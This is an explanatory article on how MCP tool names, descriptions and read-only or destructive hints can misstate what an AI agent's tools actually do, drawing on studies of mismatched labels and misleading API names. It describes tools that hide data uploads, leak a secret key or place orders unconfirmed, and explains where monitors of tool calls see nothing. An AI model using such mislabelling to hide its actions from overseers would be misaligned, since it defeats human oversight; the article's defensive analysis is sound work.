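# When tool names and descriptions misstate what an AI agent's tools do

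## How an agent learns what a tool does, and how that account can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching files, querying a database, sending an email or placing an order. Each of these abilities is a *tool*, a function outside the model that the model can call by name. The model ordinarily receives a *label* for the tool rather than the function's code. The label consists of the tool's name, a plain-language description, a schema of the arguments it accepts and, in some cases, a few declared hints about its behaviour. The model has to infer from the label what the tool is for and what calling it will do.

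What a call does depends on the code. Its *effects* are the changes it makes outside the model, including sending data elsewhere and spending money. If the label leaves out an effect (an *undeclared effect*), the agent plans without accounting for it, and a person or program that supervises the agent by reading the same label misses it too. An attacker can create an undeclared effect on purpose, and a programmer can create one by changing a function and forgetting to update its description.

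Most of the evidence comes from tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 and that agents use to discover and call tools. Thousands of MCP tools have public source code, so researchers can compare each tool's description with its code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 19,200 tools in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* and found a mismatch in about one in ten.

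### One call from start to finish

MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*. The host is the application that runs the model, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or over the internet. Each client is the host's connection to one server, so a host that uses four servers has four clients.

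*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool named `query_user_profile`. Suppose a company's support agent has this tool, and an employee asks the agent for customer 4711's email address.

The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns one label per tool. In the July 2026 version of the standard, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a label has a name, a description and an input schema. It may also have a display title, an output schema and *annotations*, which are hints about properties such as whether the tool is read-only. The profile tool's label describes a database query for a user's profile by user ID, and its input schema specifies one piece of text, `user_id`. The label contains nothing about changing the database.

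Next the host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry and places the labels in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes anything. Hosts with very many tools include less text at this point. Model Context Protocol, in its advice to host developers, gives an example in which the full definitions would take up about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). It recommends that the model first search a catalogue of names and one-line descriptions, use these alone to shortlist the tools it may want, and load the full labels only for those.

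The model compares the employee's request with the labels, chooses `query_user_profile` and writes a call with the argument `user_id: "4711"`. The host intercepts the call, and its client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request. In Li and colleagues' example, the function that the server runs selects the name and email address from that user's row, then writes the current time into the row's `last_access` column. It returns only the name and email address, which the host adds to the conversation. The model then answers the employee, and nothing in the conversation shows that the database changed.

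How much of this a user can follow depends on the host. The Model Context Protocol specification advises hosts to show which tools the model can use, indicate each call, display the arguments before sending them and ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. These are all "should" clauses, which allow exceptions, and the specification doesn't require a particular interface. A *monitor* is a person, program or model that judges an agent's calls and may stop or report them. If it works from the host's records, it has about the same information as an attentive user.

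| Step | The model sees | The user sees, if the host follows the advice | A monitor with the host's records sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server lists its tools | Nothing yet | Which tools the host makes available | The labels |
| The host loads the labels | The labels, or one-line versions of them | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| The model writes a call | Its own call | The tool's name or title, the arguments, a request for confirmation | The tool's name and the arguments |
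| The server runs the code | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The result comes back | The name and email address | The model's answer | The name and email address |

The effects occur while the server runs the code, when no observer sees anything. The code can often reach a great deal because, according to Li and colleagues, MCP servers typically run on the user's own machine with broad privileges and little isolation.

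The software checks the form of the messages. The manual for MCP's official Python kit, Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, gives the example of a call that supplies the word "ten" where the schema requires a number. The kit rejects the call before the function runs. Clients should also check structured results against the output schema, if there is one. `query_user_profile` passes any such check because its argument and result have the right form.

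Some hosts also offer a "code mode", in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools. The host runs the program in an isolated environment and gives the model only the final output. The host still relays every call the program makes, so a monitor on the host can read intermediate results that the model never receives. Model Context Protocol tells hosts to apply the same confirmation rules to these calls as to direct ones, because a user who approves the program has not approved everything it does when it runs.

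### Reads, writes and other effects

A *read* leaves data unchanged, like looking up a number in a telephone directory. A *write* changes data, like adding, correcting or erasing an entry. A tool is *read-only* if it changes nothing in its environment. `query_user_profile` mainly reads, as its name suggests, but it is not read-only because it also changes something in its environment. Sending data somewhere new also counts as an effect, even if the original stays intact, as when someone photographs a page of the directory and sends it to a stranger.

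*Destructive* has a narrower and a wider sense. On the MCP project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) uses the narrower one, contrasting the word with "additive", so erasing a directory entry is destructive but adding one is not. The wider sense also covers changes that nobody can undo. An email to a customer deletes nothing, but the sender cannot recall it, so it is additive under the project's definition and destructive in the wider sense. The profile lookup is destructive even in the narrower sense because it overwrites the previous access time, though few people would expect a warning about it.

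A call is *idempotent* if making it several times with the same arguments leaves the same state as making it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by one degree is not. The property matters when a connection breaks before the response arrives and the caller has to decide whether to try again. Repeating "set to 20" does no harm, while repeating "pay £50" could cost another £50. Idempotent calls can still do damage. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* notes that deletion is idempotent but unsafe for web requests.

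Even under this definition, whether a tool is idempotent depends on which effects are counted. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard for requests on the web, counts only the effect that the user intended. The profile lookup is idempotent by that measure, because a second call just requests the same profile again. It is not idempotent if every change to the database counts, because each call writes a later time to `last_access`.

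### A formal definition of the mismatch

Shi and colleagues turn the loose complaint that a label is wrong into a condition that one can test. They treat a tool as a pair T = (D, C), in which D is what the model can read (the name, input schema and description) and C is the code. D gives a claimed functionality, Φ_claim, and a set of claimed effects, Ψ_claim. C gives the actual functionality, Φ_act, and the set of actual effects, Ψ_act. The tool has a *description-code inconsistency* when

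(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim).

A tool is inconsistent if it does a different job from the one on its label, or if its code has at least one effect that is not disclosed on the label. The profile lookup retrieves a profile, as claimed, but it is inconsistent because it also updates `last_access` and its label lists no effects. Li and colleagues also give a harsher variant in which the function deletes the user's record and returns "ok", so the claimed function is false as well.

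A tool's function has to match its label in both directions, but its actual effects only have to be among the claimed effects, so a claimed effect that never happens does not violate the condition on effects. Suppose the developer had written that a lookup updates the access time and may notify the account's owner, but the code never notifies anyone. The actual effects {update} are a subset of the claimed effects {update, notification}, so the tool passes. This asymmetry is sensible for safety because an agent that doesn't expect a change may cause one without knowing, while expecting a notification that never comes leads only to some needless care. If the missing effect is the tool's purpose, as with an email tool that sends no email, the comparison of functions detects it.

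Because of this asymmetry, a developer can permanently satisfy the condition on effects by writing that the tool "may modify any data". Such a label would give the model almost no information. Shi and colleagues have a category for vague functions, but none for lists that overstate a tool's effects.

Li and colleagues extend the same leniency to function. They are looking for concealed behaviour, so they ignore features that the tool's author claims but the code lacks. A tool described as searching the cloud that searches only the local disk therefore passes under their rule but fails under that of Shi and colleagues. This difference affects any comparison of the two papers' counts.

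### Seven ways to mislabel a file search

Shi and colleagues distinguish four types that concern function and three that concern effects. They explain all seven with variations on one imaginary tool, a file search.

| Type | Description the model reads | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Search local files by name | Searches cloud storage as well and merges the matches |
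| Overclaimed functionality | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed functionality | Search local files by name | Deletes the local file |
| Ambiguous functionality | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name | Builds an index of the entire disk, then searches |
| State mutation | Search local files by name | Opens the directory to reading and writing by every user of the machine, then searches |
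| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Searches, and uploads the search term to a remote server |

Only the overclaimed and misclaimed descriptions state something false. Four of the others are true but incomplete. The ambiguous description is too vague to plan with, because "process" could mean search, rename, compress or delete, and the model has to guess. With the three types that concern effects, the search still gives the user the right files, so neither the user nor the model has a reason to look further.

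The types can overlap. A tool that searches cloud storage without disclosing it must also send the search term to the cloud, which resembles data leakage. Shi and colleagues accept this and let one tool belong to several types. The scheme also has a small gap. The types for function cover code that does more than its label describes, less, or something else altogether. A tool described as searching local and cloud files that actually searches local files and email fits none of these exactly, though it plainly fails the formal definition.

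### Three real tools

One of the tools that Shi and colleagues inspected by hand submits orders to a trading exchange called MAX. According to its description, the user must explicitly approve each order at a confirmation prompt before anything happens, but the code calls the exchange's order function directly, without a prompt. A model that relies on the description has good reason to submit an order early and leave the decision to the user, who then finds the order already placed. Under MCP, the host should ask for confirmation, but a user who had read this description might well turn off the host's prompt as a duplicate.

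Another tool has the description "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (OCR is the recognition of printed characters in an image), but its code uploads the PDF to an outside service. Shi and colleagues take the description to mean that the conversion happens locally, so they count the tool as both an overclaim and a data leak. The overclaim is debatable, since "local" could refer to where the file is rather than where it is converted. The tool leaks data on either reading, because the description doesn't mention the upload and an agent converting a confidential contract would unknowingly send it to a third party.

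The last of the three is an echo tool, which should return only the message it receives but also appends the value of `SECRET_KEY`, a credential from the server's environment. The tool can do harm without altering any files, because the returned key enters the model's context and can then reach the conversation log and any other tool to which the model passes text. Of the three tools, only this one returns a result in which a person or monitor could notice a problem, since the order confirmation and the converted document look correct.

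### Where false labels come from

Some tool descriptions are accurate when written but become wrong when a developer adds a feature and doesn't update the text. This could have happened to the weather tool that Shi and colleagues describe at the start of their paper. Besides fetching the forecast, the tool stores the city the user asked about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have only wanted to improve recommendations.

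The usual way of building MCP tools adds to the problem. In the official Python kit, a developer turns a function into a tool by putting one line above it. The kit takes the tool's name from the function's name, the schema from the declared types of the arguments, and the description from the *docstring*, the explanatory text at the top of a Python function. Programmers write docstrings for colleagues, who can read the rest of the function if they want to know what it changes, but the model gets only the docstring. The kit enforces the argument types, which keeps the schema consistent with the code, but it has no similar check for the docstring.

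A tool has no description if its programmer wrote no docstring and supplied no other text. Shi and colleagues found 2,170 such tools, 11.3 percent of their collection, and suspect that some developers do not understand where the kit gets its descriptions. A model can judge these tools only by their names and argument lists.

Developers' optimism is another cause of mismatches. Overclaimed functionality was the most common type in the study, which suggests that many developers describe the tool they mean to build. Other mismatches look like mistakes. One tool's description was about local weather forecasts, but the tool queried exchange rates, and it is hard to see who would gain from that.

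Deceit can produce the same kinds of mismatch. An author who wants agents to prefer a tool can exaggerate its abilities, and one who wants to collect data can write a bland description that omits the transfer. Comparing the label with the code doesn't show whether a mismatch is deliberate. The `SECRET_KEY` in the echo tool, for example, could be an attempt at theft or a leftover from a test. Deliberately misdescribing the code is different from tool poisoning, in which an attacker puts instructions to the model in the label.

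### Tools whose effects depend on their arguments

The formal definition assigns each tool one fixed set of effects, but the effects of many tools depend on their arguments. The Model Context Protocol specification contains an example, `execute_sql`, whose main argument is a command in SQL, the standard language for databases. Under the same label, such a tool normally reads data when given a `SELECT` command but can delete a whole table when given `DROP TABLE`. If the developer labels the tool for typical use, the label hides the fact that it can delete data. Labeling it for the worst case makes every harmless query look dangerous, and users who have to approve hundreds of them will probably stop reading the prompts.

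Shi and colleagues found a tool of this kind that was described as executing SQL queries "safely" on a database of salaries. Its code ran any command it received without validating it and made the changes permanent.

Web developers had this problem long before agents existed. Fielding discusses addresses such as `page?do=delete`, in which a parameter selects the action, and says the page's owner is responsible for refusing that action when it arrives as a request that is only supposed to read. Otherwise, a search engine's indexing program, which follows every link it finds, would delete pages.

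The Model Context Protocol (MCP) interest group on annotations has not settled whether hints should be able to change from one call to the next, and one draft proposal before it concerns "preflight checks" on tools. For now, a monitor has to read the arguments to judge what a call will change. This works tolerably well with SQL, because the command itself shows most of the change, but it does not work at all with an argument like `job_id: 17`, which doesn't show what the job will do.

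### Which changes count

Almost any program changes something when it runs. Servers write log entries, cache recent answers and count requests for billing. If all of these changes count as effects, hardly any tool is read-only and the term is no longer useful. But excluding them all would let developers hide many changes by calling them housekeeping.

Fielding judges side effects by whether the person making the request is responsible for them. A type of web request is "safe" if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, even if the server appends a line to its access log or charges an advertiser's account when somebody selects an advertisement. The person making the request did not ask for those changes and is not accountable for them. IBM's guidance on MCP annotations is much stricter. It marks its example of a tool that reads configuration but may modify a cache as "not read-only".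 Shi and colleagues count stored query history and analytics reports as undeclared effects even where the developer meant no harm. For resource consumption, they use a cost threshold, which somebody has to set.

`query_user_profile` falls between these positions. A web engineer could regard its update of `last_access` as bookkeeping, like a log entry, while Li and colleagues call it an undeclared side effect. Its importance depends on what other software does with the column. If the company deletes accounts that have gone two years without access, and an agent reads ten thousand profiles to compile a report, each lookup updates `last_access` and the next clean-up spares all of those accounts. Under Fielding's rule, the agent would not be held responsible, because it asked only to read. But the rule would be of little help to someone deciding beforehand whether to run the agent, who would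 need to know that the column would change.

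## What API names promise about effects, and where they fail

When a tool has no description, its name is most of the information the model has about it. `get_invoice` suggests a read because programmers have used "get" for reads for decades, in web requests, cloud services and ordinary code. Several organisations have written down such conventions, which differ in how precisely they define each verb and in whether any software checks that the code matches the definition.

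### HTTP methods

HTTP, the protocol of the web, has the most exact definitions. Every request begins with a method, a single word such as GET, POST or DELETE. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) records whether each method is safe (essentially read-only) and whether it is idempotent (repeating a request has the same intended effect as sending it once). In the June 2022 version, 8 of the 39 named methods are safe, including GET, HEAD and SEARCH. Another 27, such as PUT and DELETE, are unsafe but idempotent. Only CONNECT, LOCK, PATCH and POST are neither. A program can therefore decide from the method alone whether to send a request unasked or to repeat one.

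A lot of software depends on safe HTTP methods being harmless. Browsers can fetch pages before the user clicks on them because, as MDN notes, they can call a safe method without risk of harm. thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* adds browser extensions and small scripts to the list of programs that need the distinction between safe and unsafe methods.

But the protocol cannot make a server comply. According to Fielding, a server that refuses a method has to return a list of the methods it does accept. The client gets no similar notice when a server accepts a GET request and then deletes something. The HTTP/1.0 standard, as reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *12.2 Safe Methods*, already acknowledged that nobody can ensure that servers follow the convention.

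The best-known failure came in May 2005, when Google released Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by sending GET requests for the links on a page in advance, as the standard allows. Some web applications, including the online organiser Backpack, had built their "delete" buttons as ordinary links, so the accelerator followed them and erased users' data. An "Are you sure?" prompt gave no protection if it was a script that ran only when somebody clicked. Under the standard, the applications were at fault, but neither their users nor the accelerator could have detected the problem from the request method.

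The opposite mismatch, a read that looks like a write, is common. A GET request carries its query in the URL, which is a problem when the query is long or private. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) explain in *The HTTP QUERY Method* that a request may pass through many systems with unknown size limits, and that servers are more likely to log the URL than the request body. Many developers therefore send searches by POST, which can carry the query in the body. An observer then needs specific knowledge of the server to recognise the request as a read.

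Their remedy is a new method called QUERY, which became a web standard in June 2026. It carries the question in the request body, as POST does, but it is defined as safe and idempotent, so software may store the answers and retry automatically. A QUERY can still change something on the server, because Reschke and colleagues let the server create additional resources, such as a temporary page that holds the results. Like GET, QUERY describes what the client asks for, and a badly written server could do something else.

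### Verbs in cloud services and in MCP

Google's design rules for its public APIs (the interfaces through which programs call a service) define five standard methods. Get retrieves one item, List retrieves several, and Create, Update and Delete do what their names suggest. Each corresponds to an HTTP method. For example, Get and List use GET, while Create uses POST. Operations that fit none of the five, such as cancelling a job, become "custom methods" with their own verbs.

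Google also publishes a linter, a program that checks interface definitions against these rules. It can detect that a method named Get uses the wrong HTTP method, but it doesn't check the code that carries out the request. An agent also can't tell from the verb Delete whether users can reverse the change, because Google allows a "soft" Delete, which only marks an item as deleted so that an Undelete call can restore it.

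Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a larger vocabulary, with names like `DescribeInstances` and `PutObject`. It also assigns every operation one of five access levels: List, Read, Write, Tagging or Permissions management. The verb and level usually agree, but the verb alone doesn't determine the level. `PutObject`, which stores a file, is classified as Write, while `PutBucketPolicy`, which changes who may open a whole collection of files, is classified as Permissions management.

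AWS refuses any request that the caller's permissions do not cover. Those permissions list operation names, often with a wildcard, as in `ec2:Describe*`. AWS compares the name in the request with the names in the policy, and does not check what the operation actually does. An administrator who grants `Get*` as "read-only" access is therefore relying on whoever names the operations to name them accurately, including operations that AWS has yet to add.

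MCP's naming guidance covers much less. Since November 2025, its specification has recommended that tool names be 1 to 128 characters long and use only unaccented Latin letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. It also recommends that no two tools on one server share a name, though tools on different servers still can, which attackers can exploit. None of this guidance concerns what a tool does, so a server can give the name `get_status` to a tool that empties a database. MCP has no list of verbs, and servers instead describe a tool's effects in its description and in optional hints.

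MCP tool names have whatever meaning their authors bring from elsewhere. The official Python kit names a tool after its function by default, so how programmers name functions matters a good deal. Researchers have studied these naming habits for about twenty years.

### What programmers mean by a verb

In 2007, Høst and Østvold of the Norwegian Computing Center set out to derive the meanings of verbs from their use, as dictionary writers do. For *The Programmer's Lexicon, Volume I*, they collected 1.2 million methods (Java's term for functions) from well-known applications. They recorded ten yes-or-no attributes for each method, such as whether it contains a loop, returns nothing, or writes to a *field* (a value stored in an object). Then they grouped the methods by the first word of their names.

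They measured how precise a verb is by its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

in which pᵢ is the share of the verb's methods that have the i-th combination of attributes. If every method with a given verb had the same combination, H would be 0. If the methods were spread evenly over four combinations, H would be 2 bits, and the verb would tell a reader less about the code.

Nearly a third of all the methods began with "get". The lexicon describes them as methods that often read state and rarely manipulate it, as most programmers would expect. But "rarely" is relative to methods named with other verbs, so a "get" method may still manipulate state. The same researchers later remarked that "get" methods vary more than one might think.

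That later work, from 2009, turned the dictionary into a checker. Høst and Østvold, in *Debugging Method Names*, used 100 Java applications and libraries with about 1.09 million usable methods. They looked for naming patterns, such as "contains" followed by anything, that occurred in at least half of the applications and covered at least 100 methods. For each pattern and each attribute *a* they calculated a frequency:

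ξₐ = (methods with the pattern that have attribute *a*) / (all methods with the pattern).

They compared this frequency with those of other patterns. If it fell in the lowest 5 percent, their rule was that methods with such names should not have the attribute. If it fell in the highest 5 percent, their rule was that such methods should have it. They say a method that breaks a rule has a *naming bug*.

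For example, `containsField`, from the programming tool AspectJ, sounds like it returns yes or no, but it searches for a field and returns the field itself. It broke three rules for "contains" methods, and the checker suggested "find" instead. `isCaching`, from the build tool Ant, is more worrying because it sounds like it only checks whether caching is on, but calling it turns caching on or off.

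In most of the applications, about 1 to 2 percent of the methods that the rules covered had a naming bug. The researchers acknowledge that this rate depends partly on where they drew the line for "rare". It also depends on how closely the code follows common practice. JUnit, a testing library whose programmers were known to care about names, had a rather high rate of 3.5 percent. When Høst and Østvold inspected 50 reported bugs by hand, they judged 30 percent to be false positives, mainly "get" methods that were slightly complex and methods that contained logging code.

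For an agent, the checker's choice of attributes is a bigger limitation than its false alarms. The checker detects when a method writes to a field in memory, but it has no attribute for deleting a file, sending data over a network or spending money. A method called `getReport` that emails the report to a stranger could therefore pass every rule. The 1 to 2 percent figure measures unusual naming, and only weakly indicates how often names hide effects outside the program.

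### Names that contradict the code

In *Linguistic antipatterns*, Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol (2015) read samples of code from three open-source Java projects and sorted the inconsistencies they found between names, comments and code into 17 types. Twelve of these types concern methods that do more than their names and comments suggest, do less, or do the opposite.

Only one of the twelve types deals directly with undeclared effects, the "get" method that does more than return a value. The example is `getImageData` from the programming environment Eclipse. A reader would expect it to return the object's stored `imageData` value, but it creates new image data on every call and overwrites the old value. Most of the other types concern the kind of value a method returns, such as an "is" method that returns a number. Types where the name or comment claims more than the code does can also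 matter for safety. One covers comments that describe a condition the code never tests, much like the trading tool whose description mentioned a confirmation prompt that did not exist.

The researchers ran two surveys to find out whether programmers object to these mismatches. In the first, 30 developers who did not know the projects judged 25 pieces of code, 17 with a mismatch and 8 without, and nobody told them what the study was about. On average, 69 percent considered the mismatches poor practice. The second survey went to 14 developers who worked on the code in question and first received an explanation of each mismatch. Only 51 percent of them objected. The projects later removed 5 of the 47 examples shown.

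Both groups were small, and most of the people invited did not reply. Still, people who know some code well are plausibly less bothered by its misleading names, since they no longer need the names to tell them what it does. An agent is more like the outsiders. More than 80 percent of the outsiders condemned "get" methods that return nothing, methods named like questions that return no answer, and comments that contradict the name or declaration. Fewer condemned "get" methods with extra behaviour. Programmers notice a missing answer as soon as they use the function, whereas an additional change can go unnoticed for a long time.

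In the projects they scanned, Arnaoudova and colleagues found that only 2.65 percent of *accessors*, "get" methods meant to return a stored value, did more than that. Their detection program was right about 72 percent of the time across all types, so the true share may well be lower.

In a much larger 2018 study, *A Large-scale Empirical Study on Linguistic Antipatterns Affecting APIs*, Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues ran the same detector on 1,642 releases of 75 popular Java libraries. They concentrated on public methods, which other people's programs can call, so this study is the closest of these to the situation of an agent using somebody else's tools. Of 1.6 million public methods, 33,633 (2.1 percent) had at least one mismatch, and 64 percent of releases contained one or more. The detector flagged 2,680 of the roughly 406,000 "get" methods (about 0.7 percent) for doing more than they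 should.

The researchers then asked whether misleading names cause bugs. They examined 14,743 projects that used the libraries and looked at the moment when each project first called a given method. First calls to methods with a mismatch introduced a bug in 122 cases and did not in 2,612. For the other methods the numbers were 1,980 and 54,918. The odds ratio is

(122 / 2,612) / (1,980 / 54,918) ≈ 1.29,

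so the odds of a bug were 29 percent higher with a misleading name, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

Aghajani and colleagues found that three types of mismatch were significantly associated with bugs, all involving methods that do less than their names or comments suggest. But in the cases where they read the code, the name did not appear to have caused the bug. All the bugs in one group, for instance, involved `toJson`, a method that converts data to a text format and writes the result to a destination given by the caller. The detector flagged the method because it returns nothing, but its documentation explains where the result goes. The researchers found a similar pattern in questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Methods with a mismatch were about twice as likely to appear in questions, but the misleading name could have caused the problem in only three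 of the 135 questions they examined.

This is decent evidence that programmers cope with the misleading names common in Java libraries. I would not extend it to agents without further argument, because programmers have help that an agent often lacks. They can read the documentation, which existed for 84 percent of the library methods that projects used, and they can test their program before anyone depends on it. An agent typically picks a tool and calls it on real data within seconds.

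Other words in a name can be as informative as the verb. *On the structure and semantics of identifier names containing closed syntactic category* (Newman, Peruma and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,275 names that contain small words such as "if", "all" and "on". In `warn_if_error`, "if" means the warning is conditional, and in `find_all_textures`, "all" gives the scope of the search. The study concerns what programmers express with these words and does not measure how often the code matches them. But it suggests that a check of verbs alone could miss dangerous errors, such as a tool named `delete_if_empty` that also deletes full folders.

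### Exceptions in widely used services

The Java studies mostly concern changes inside a running program. In large services, some operations have effects that their names don't suggest, with more serious consequences. Many of these are deliberate features that the vendor documents.

Some "get" operations return credentials. `GetSecretValue`, in AWS's store for passwords and keys, returns the secret itself. The verb is accurate because the call doesn't change the secret, and AWS classifies the operation as Read. `GetSessionToken` goes further and issues new temporary credentials. Whoever receives the output of either call can use it to make changes, so a monitor that allows every "get" may allow the first step of a much larger action.

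Amazon's queue service, SQS, holds messages until a program processes them. `ReceiveMessage` sounds like a read, but it also hides the message from other readers, by default for 30 seconds, so that two programs don't process the same message. If an agent looks through a queue of customer orders, the program that should ship those orders can't see them until the hiding period ends. SQS also counts how many times each message has been received. If the owner has set a limit, SQS moves messages that exceed it to a separate queue for failures, so an agent could take an order out of normal processing just by reading it a few times. AWS gives `ReceiveMessage` the access level Read, but gives `ChangeMessageVisibility`, which adjusts the same hiding period, the level Write.

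**Queries that write.** A SQL `SELECT` can do more than read data, because it can call functions that have side effects. In PostgreSQL, `SELECT nextval('order_numbers')` takes the next number from a sequence, and cancelling the transaction doesn't put it back. `SELECT pg_terminate_backend(4711)` disconnects another session. A developer can also define a function that deletes rows and run it with `SELECT`. To judge such a command, a monitor would have to know what each function it calls does.

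In Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, an account with only the `get` permission on `pods/exec` could run any command in a program's container, including one that deletes files. Kubernetes derives the permission a request needs from its HTTP method, so a GET request needs `get` and a POST request needs `create`. Running a command in a container requires a two-way connection, and WebSocket, one protocol for opening such a connection, has to start with a GET request. The problem came from combining two reasonable conventions, not from a naming mistake. Version 1.35 of Kubernetes added a check for the `create` permission in this case.

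### Ten operations sorted by verb

A crude monitor could classify operations by the first word of their names, treating "get", "describe", "receive", "select", "contains" and "is" as reads and everything else as writes. It would make two kinds of error. A *missed change* is an operation that it classifies as a read but that changes something, and a *false alarm* is one that it classifies as a write but that changes nothing. Updates to access logs and last-used dates don't count as changes here.

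| Operation | Judged by verb | What the call does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS `DescribeInstances` | Read | Lists virtual machines | Correct |
| AWS `GetSecretValue` | Read | Returns a password or key | Correct |
| AspectJ `containsField` | Read | Finds a field and returns it | Correct |
| AWS `ReceiveMessage` | Read | Returns messages and hides them from other readers | Missed change |
| PostgreSQL `SELECT nextval(...)` | Read | Uses up a number in a sequence | Missed change |
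| Kubernetes `GET` on `pods/exec`, with a command that deletes a file | Read | Runs the command | Missed change |
| Ant `isCaching` | Read | Turns caching on or off | Missed change |
| AWS `DeleteObject` | Write | Deletes a stored file, or marks it as deleted | Correct |
| Elasticsearch `POST /_search` | Write | Searches documents | False alarm |
| GitHub `POST /markdown` | Write | Converts text to a web page format and returns it | False alarm |

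The monitor is right about four operations, misses four changes and raises two false alarms. The sample deliberately includes exceptions to illustrate them, so its error rate doesn't estimate how often the monitor would be wrong about API operations in general. The monitor would do far better on a random sample.

The result also depends on what counts as a change. If last-used dates counted, `GetSecretValue` would be a fifth missed change, because AWS records the date a secret was last retrieved. A security team would probably like the "correct" verdict on that operation least of all, because a read/write distinction ignores how valuable the data is.

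The two errors need different remedies. An operator can fix false alarms one at a time, for example by adding `POST /_search` to a list of known reads after the first few needless prompts. Missed changes produce no prompt, so nothing alerts the operator to correct them.

Suppose an agent has 50 tools whose names begin with "get", and each has the same independent chance *p* of making an unexpected change. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. That is about 30 percent at the 0.7 percent rate from the Java libraries, and about 74 percent at the 2.65 percent rate that Arnaoudova and colleagues found among accessors. Neither rate comes from agents' tools, and many of the changes counted are as trivial as replacing an image in memory. Shi and colleagues found a mismatch in about one MCP tool in ten, but that figure concerns the whole label, so it is not a rate for names alone.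 Still, this rough calculation suggests that a naming convention can be right about nearly every tool and still be wrong about at least one in a large collection.

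## Read-only, destructive and other hints that tools declare about themselves

A server can declare a tool's effects so that an agent doesn't have to guess them from the verb in the tool's name. Since the revision of 26 March 2025, MCP has let servers do this in *annotations*, which are part of the tool's label. Annotations consist of a display title and four optional true-or-false hints. The host can read the hints before a call and decide, for example, whether to ask the user for confirmation. But the protocol doesn't check the hints against the tool's code.

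### The four hints and their defaults

The Model Context Protocol's schema reference defines the hints, and the project's blog gives an example of what a client could do with each.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing | What a client may do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things (if false, it only adds) | True | Show a warning first |
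| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments changes nothing further | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True | Treat the output as untrusted |

The destructive and idempotent hints are meaningful only for tools that are not read-only. Unlike the other hints, `openWorldHint` matters after the call as well as before it, because a result from outside may contain text that a stranger wrote. Its meaning also depends on where the server runs, since "outside" could mean beyond the user's machine or beyond the company's network.

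If a server sends no hints about a tool, the client should assume by default that the tool changes things, may delete them, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with external entities. In the manual for the official C# kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, these defaults apply to each field separately, so a tool that declares only `readOnlyHint: false` still counts as destructive.

A client that follows the defaults already treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, so `destructiveHint: true` doesn't change its behaviour. Only values that make a tool seem safer can do that, and a dishonest author would choose those values.

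Model Context Protocol (2026) lists 9 major and 12 minor changes in the revision of 28 July 2026, none of which is about the hints. They remain optional, and clients must still treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. However, one minor change affects them indirectly, because servers must now state how long a client may keep a copy of the tool list (five minutes in the specification's example). A client may therefore keep using an old hint after the author has corrected it, unless the server notifies the client of the change.

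### Why honest authors get hints wrong

Under the C# manual's strict definition, a read-only tool has no side effects beyond its use of computing resources, and it doesn't create, update or delete data in any system. A tool author who applies the manual's definitions literally has to declare `query_user_profile`, the lookup that also updates the access time, as destructive and neither read-only nor idempotent. Only `openWorldHint` gets a reassuring value, because the tool uses only the company's own database.

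These hints make looking up an email address appear at least as dangerous as deleting the customer. A host that acts on them would warn the employee before every lookup. The tool's author can stop the warnings by declaring the lookup tool read-only, and many engineers would consider that fair.

The hints also reveal little about data that leaves the machine. The PDF converter that uploads documents to an outside service changes nothing on the user's computer, so its author could call it read-only under the schema's wording. That label is harder to defend under the C# manual's wording, because the upload creates data in another system. Setting `openWorldHint: true` would at least disclose the outside contact, but a web search tool has the same value, so a user can't tell whether a tool sends out three search words or a whole contract.

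Some authors misunderstand a hint. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) gives server authors a checklist with three example tools. It marks `delete_user` as not idempotent, on the grounds that deleting twice is not the same as deleting once, and `send_webhook` (which sends an automatic message to another program) as idempotent. Both look wrong under MCP's definition. A second deletion normally finds nothing left to delete, while a second webhook is a second message. If the receiving program ships an order for each message, a client that relies on the hint and retries after a lost connection could cause two shipments. The mistake about deletion only makes a client avoid retries that would normally be safe.

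Generating the hints by rule avoids some of these slips. StackOne, a company that supplies connectors to other firms' software, has its authors list each action's effects and derives the hints from the list. An action is read-only if all its effects are "read" or "search", and destructive if any of them is "delete". The hints are consistent, but they can be wrong if the list or the rule is flawed. For example, an action that replaces a customer's address would be marked non-destructive if it were listed as a "write", although it overwrites data. Authors can correct such cases by setting a hint by hand.

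### The dispute over flags that a client can't trust

Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the original proposal for annotations. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer answered that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title, which only affects what the user sees.

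As a compromise, the designers called every field a hint and required clients to distrust hints by default, but allowed a client to rely on hints from a server it has reason to trust. The rule in the schema reference stays close to Hosmer's position: clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

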